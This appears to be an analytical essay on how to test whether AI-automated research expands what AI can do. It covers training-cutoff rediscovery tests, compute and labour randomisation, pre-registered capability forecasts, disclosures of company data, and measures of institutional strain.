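Keeping later information out of a model's training data is hard. Information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War got past talkie's filters. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check based on 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. Models with early cutoffs generally assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of later events, but this wasn't enough to rule out leaks, so the researchers also asked the models about each event directly.

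Later training can also leak knowledge. Levine and colleagues used a modern Claude model to judge talkie's answers. In a test of whether a model could invent the Transformer, a modern judge might reward answers that happened to resemble today's designs.

A small test is cheap. *GPT-1905*, whose training text stops just before Einstein published special relativity, was trained on 64 chips. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training talkie took about 2 × 10^22 operations. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, one chip would take about 14,000 hours, which costs about $35,000 at $2.50 an hour. A frontier-sized run of 10^26 operations would cost about $170 million at that rate.

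This difference matters because small models' failures are weak evidence about what large models can do. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried a cheaper method. They trained models of 4 to 12 billion parameters to forget one of 20 well-known algorithms, then gave them a programming problem that called for it. There were 9 algorithms that none of the three models recovered without hints in 128 attempts at each, including Strassen's 1969 method for multiplying matrices. Yet the AI-generated method that OpenAI published in October 2026 multiplies very large matrices in fewer operations than any method people had found. The models' successes are also uncertain evidence, because they may not have completely forgotten the algorithms.

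Researchers can avoid retraining by testing a model on papers published after its training cutoff. In *Reconstruction*, Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026) gave models the works that a paper cited and asked for five guesses at its main idea. On 236 papers too recent for any of the models to have seen, a group of four models that reviewed one another's guesses produced a match 31% of the time. But the reference lists were a substantial hint, since people who already had the idea had chosen them. Few of the papers are likely to be as important as the Transformer paper.

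A fair test also has to count wrong answers. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) show in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* that a model makes one discovery for every false idea if half of its plausible new ideas are right, but only one for every 99 if 1% are right. A system that proposed the Transformer along with a thousand bad designs would have found it only if it had the resources to test them all. In the same experiments, on materials and DNA, models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once. A model could therefore fail a cutoff test partly because of how researchers had assembled the old text.

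Clear success at rediscovering the Transformer would refute the argument that AI can only tune existing architectures, but it would not show that AI can reach designs that people would miss, because people found the Transformer themselves.

### Randomising labour and compute

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues would randomise labour as well, but warn that this is expensive. It would be cheaper to vary the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

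Doubling labour would reveal little about whether more labour can speed up research without limit. Under Forethought's formula, if labour and compute are equally important and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.83, even unlimited labour makes research only about 30 times as fast. At an elasticity of 1, there is no limit. But doubling labour makes research 1.40 times as fast in the first case and 1.41 times as fast in the second, a difference no realistic trial could detect. With a hundred times the labour, research is 6 times as fast in the first case and 10 times as fast in the second. Companies can vary AI labour that much, but not the number of people.

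These trials would mainly show how long progress could keep accelerating without more chips. To learn whether automated research expands what AI can do, companies would also have to look at what each team found. They could give some teams, chosen at random, enough compute to test ideas at several scales. If agents on those teams proposed and confirmed more unusual designs than agents on other teams, that would suggest that agents had been keeping to small changes because they had too little compute to test bigger ones, not because they lacked ideas.

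Companies could also compare the models built by teams with and without AI agents when both reach the same score, rather than on the same date. If the models then had the same strengths and gaps, AI would have changed only the speed of development. But a team without AI might take years to catch up, and few researchers would now want to join it. Teams in the same company also copy one another's ideas, which makes their results look more alike.

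Ho and Whitfill don't expect experiments to settle the debate. Testing whether a method works at the frontier takes a frontier-sized training run, which few organisations can afford. Researchers would still need a model to interpret the results, and the standard models have serious gaps. For example, the Jones model sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that enough researchers could make almost unlimited progress in five minutes.

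### Naming the tasks in advance

One reader replied to Ho and Whitfill that it would be better to track the abilities AI still lacks, such as learning from little data and continuing to learn while in use. An independent group could list tasks that need such abilities and check that no current system can do them within a fixed budget. If a system fails a task 300 times in a row, its success rate is very probably below 1%.

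For each task, forecasters would record beforehand the index score at which they expect AI to succeed and the date by which they expect human-led research with the same resources to reach that score. If recursive self-improvement only shortens development time, AI should succeed before the forecast dates but at roughly the forecast scores.

Suppose one task is to learn an office's unwritten procedures from five examples and still follow them a month later. Suppose also that forecasters expect a system to manage this at an index score of 220, and doubt that human-led research would produce such a system within 20 years. If an automated laboratory's system succeeds two years later with a score of 175, that would be strong evidence that recursive self-improvement expands what AI can do. The evidence would be stronger still if the record of gains showed that agents had proposed the method.

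Nobody can observe what human-led research would have done, so the second forecast can never be checked. Forecasters have often underestimated AI, and if AI can do a task earlier than they expected, they may only have underestimated it again. To allow for this, they could make forecasts for ordinary tasks too. If AI could also do those at much lower scores than expected, forecasting error would be the more likely explanation.

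The group would have to keep the tasks secret and test systems on new versions, or companies might train for them. The tasks also need to be hard enough to stay useful as systems improve. Chan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of all Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. No list can include an ability that nobody has imagined, so the group should agree in advance how it would judge such an ability.

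### What companies know but don't publish

Companies already have much of the data that these tests need. They know how much compute each of their models took to train, while outside estimates have been unreliable since 2024. They also know how much of their research spending goes to people, experiments and running AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on spending on agents, and they also ask for measurements of algorithmic efficiency at several scales and results on how well AI works alone on real training problems. To interpret a fixed-compute curve, outsiders would also need to know how the gains from reinforcement learning grow with compute, but companies have published little about this.

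Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures, including how researchers spend their time, how companies divide their compute, and how much AI contributes to major decisions. Most of them track how much research has been automated, or whether people can still supervise it. These would be valuable for safety, but they wouldn't show whether self-improvement expands what AI can do, because a company could automate all its research and still produce only better Transformers.

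According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have reported figures on their staff's productivity and use of AI. OpenAI has also reported how fast its researchers run experiments and how often people have to step in on tasks of different lengths. These figures mostly measure speed.

Companies have commercial reasons to keep a detailed record of gains secret, since it would show competitors which methods work. Anthropic redacted much of METR's assessment for the same reason. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report sensitive figures confidentially to governments, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. A total would hide the record's most useful detail, but an auditor could publish how much progress came from each type of gain without describing any method.

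### Measuring the strain on institutions

None of these tests can show whether speed alone is enough to reorganise society. To find out, researchers would need to measure changes outside the laboratory, such as how long after a model's release half the firms in an industry use it routinely, or how long after the first serious warning about a danger a rule addresses it. They could also track how long users take to install security fixes and how long displaced workers take to find similar jobs.

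Institutional delays, such as the time a government takes to write a rule, are worth measuring both in months and by how many points AI gains on a capability index in that time. If the number of points stayed steady after AI development sped up, institutions would be keeping pace, and the claim that speed is enough would look much weaker.

Chan and colleagues warn that rapid progress could push governments into hasty restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce, though it could also persuade them to make overdue reforms. Researchers should therefore check both how quickly governments make new rules and how often they have to repeal or rewrite them.

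Researchers could separate the effects of speed from those of new abilities by looking at harms that older models could already have caused. If such harms increase mainly where AI use grows faster than institutions can respond, speed is probably responsible. An industry-wide slowdown would provide another test. If institutions began to catch up while companies kept using their existing models, the pace of change would have been a large part of the problem.
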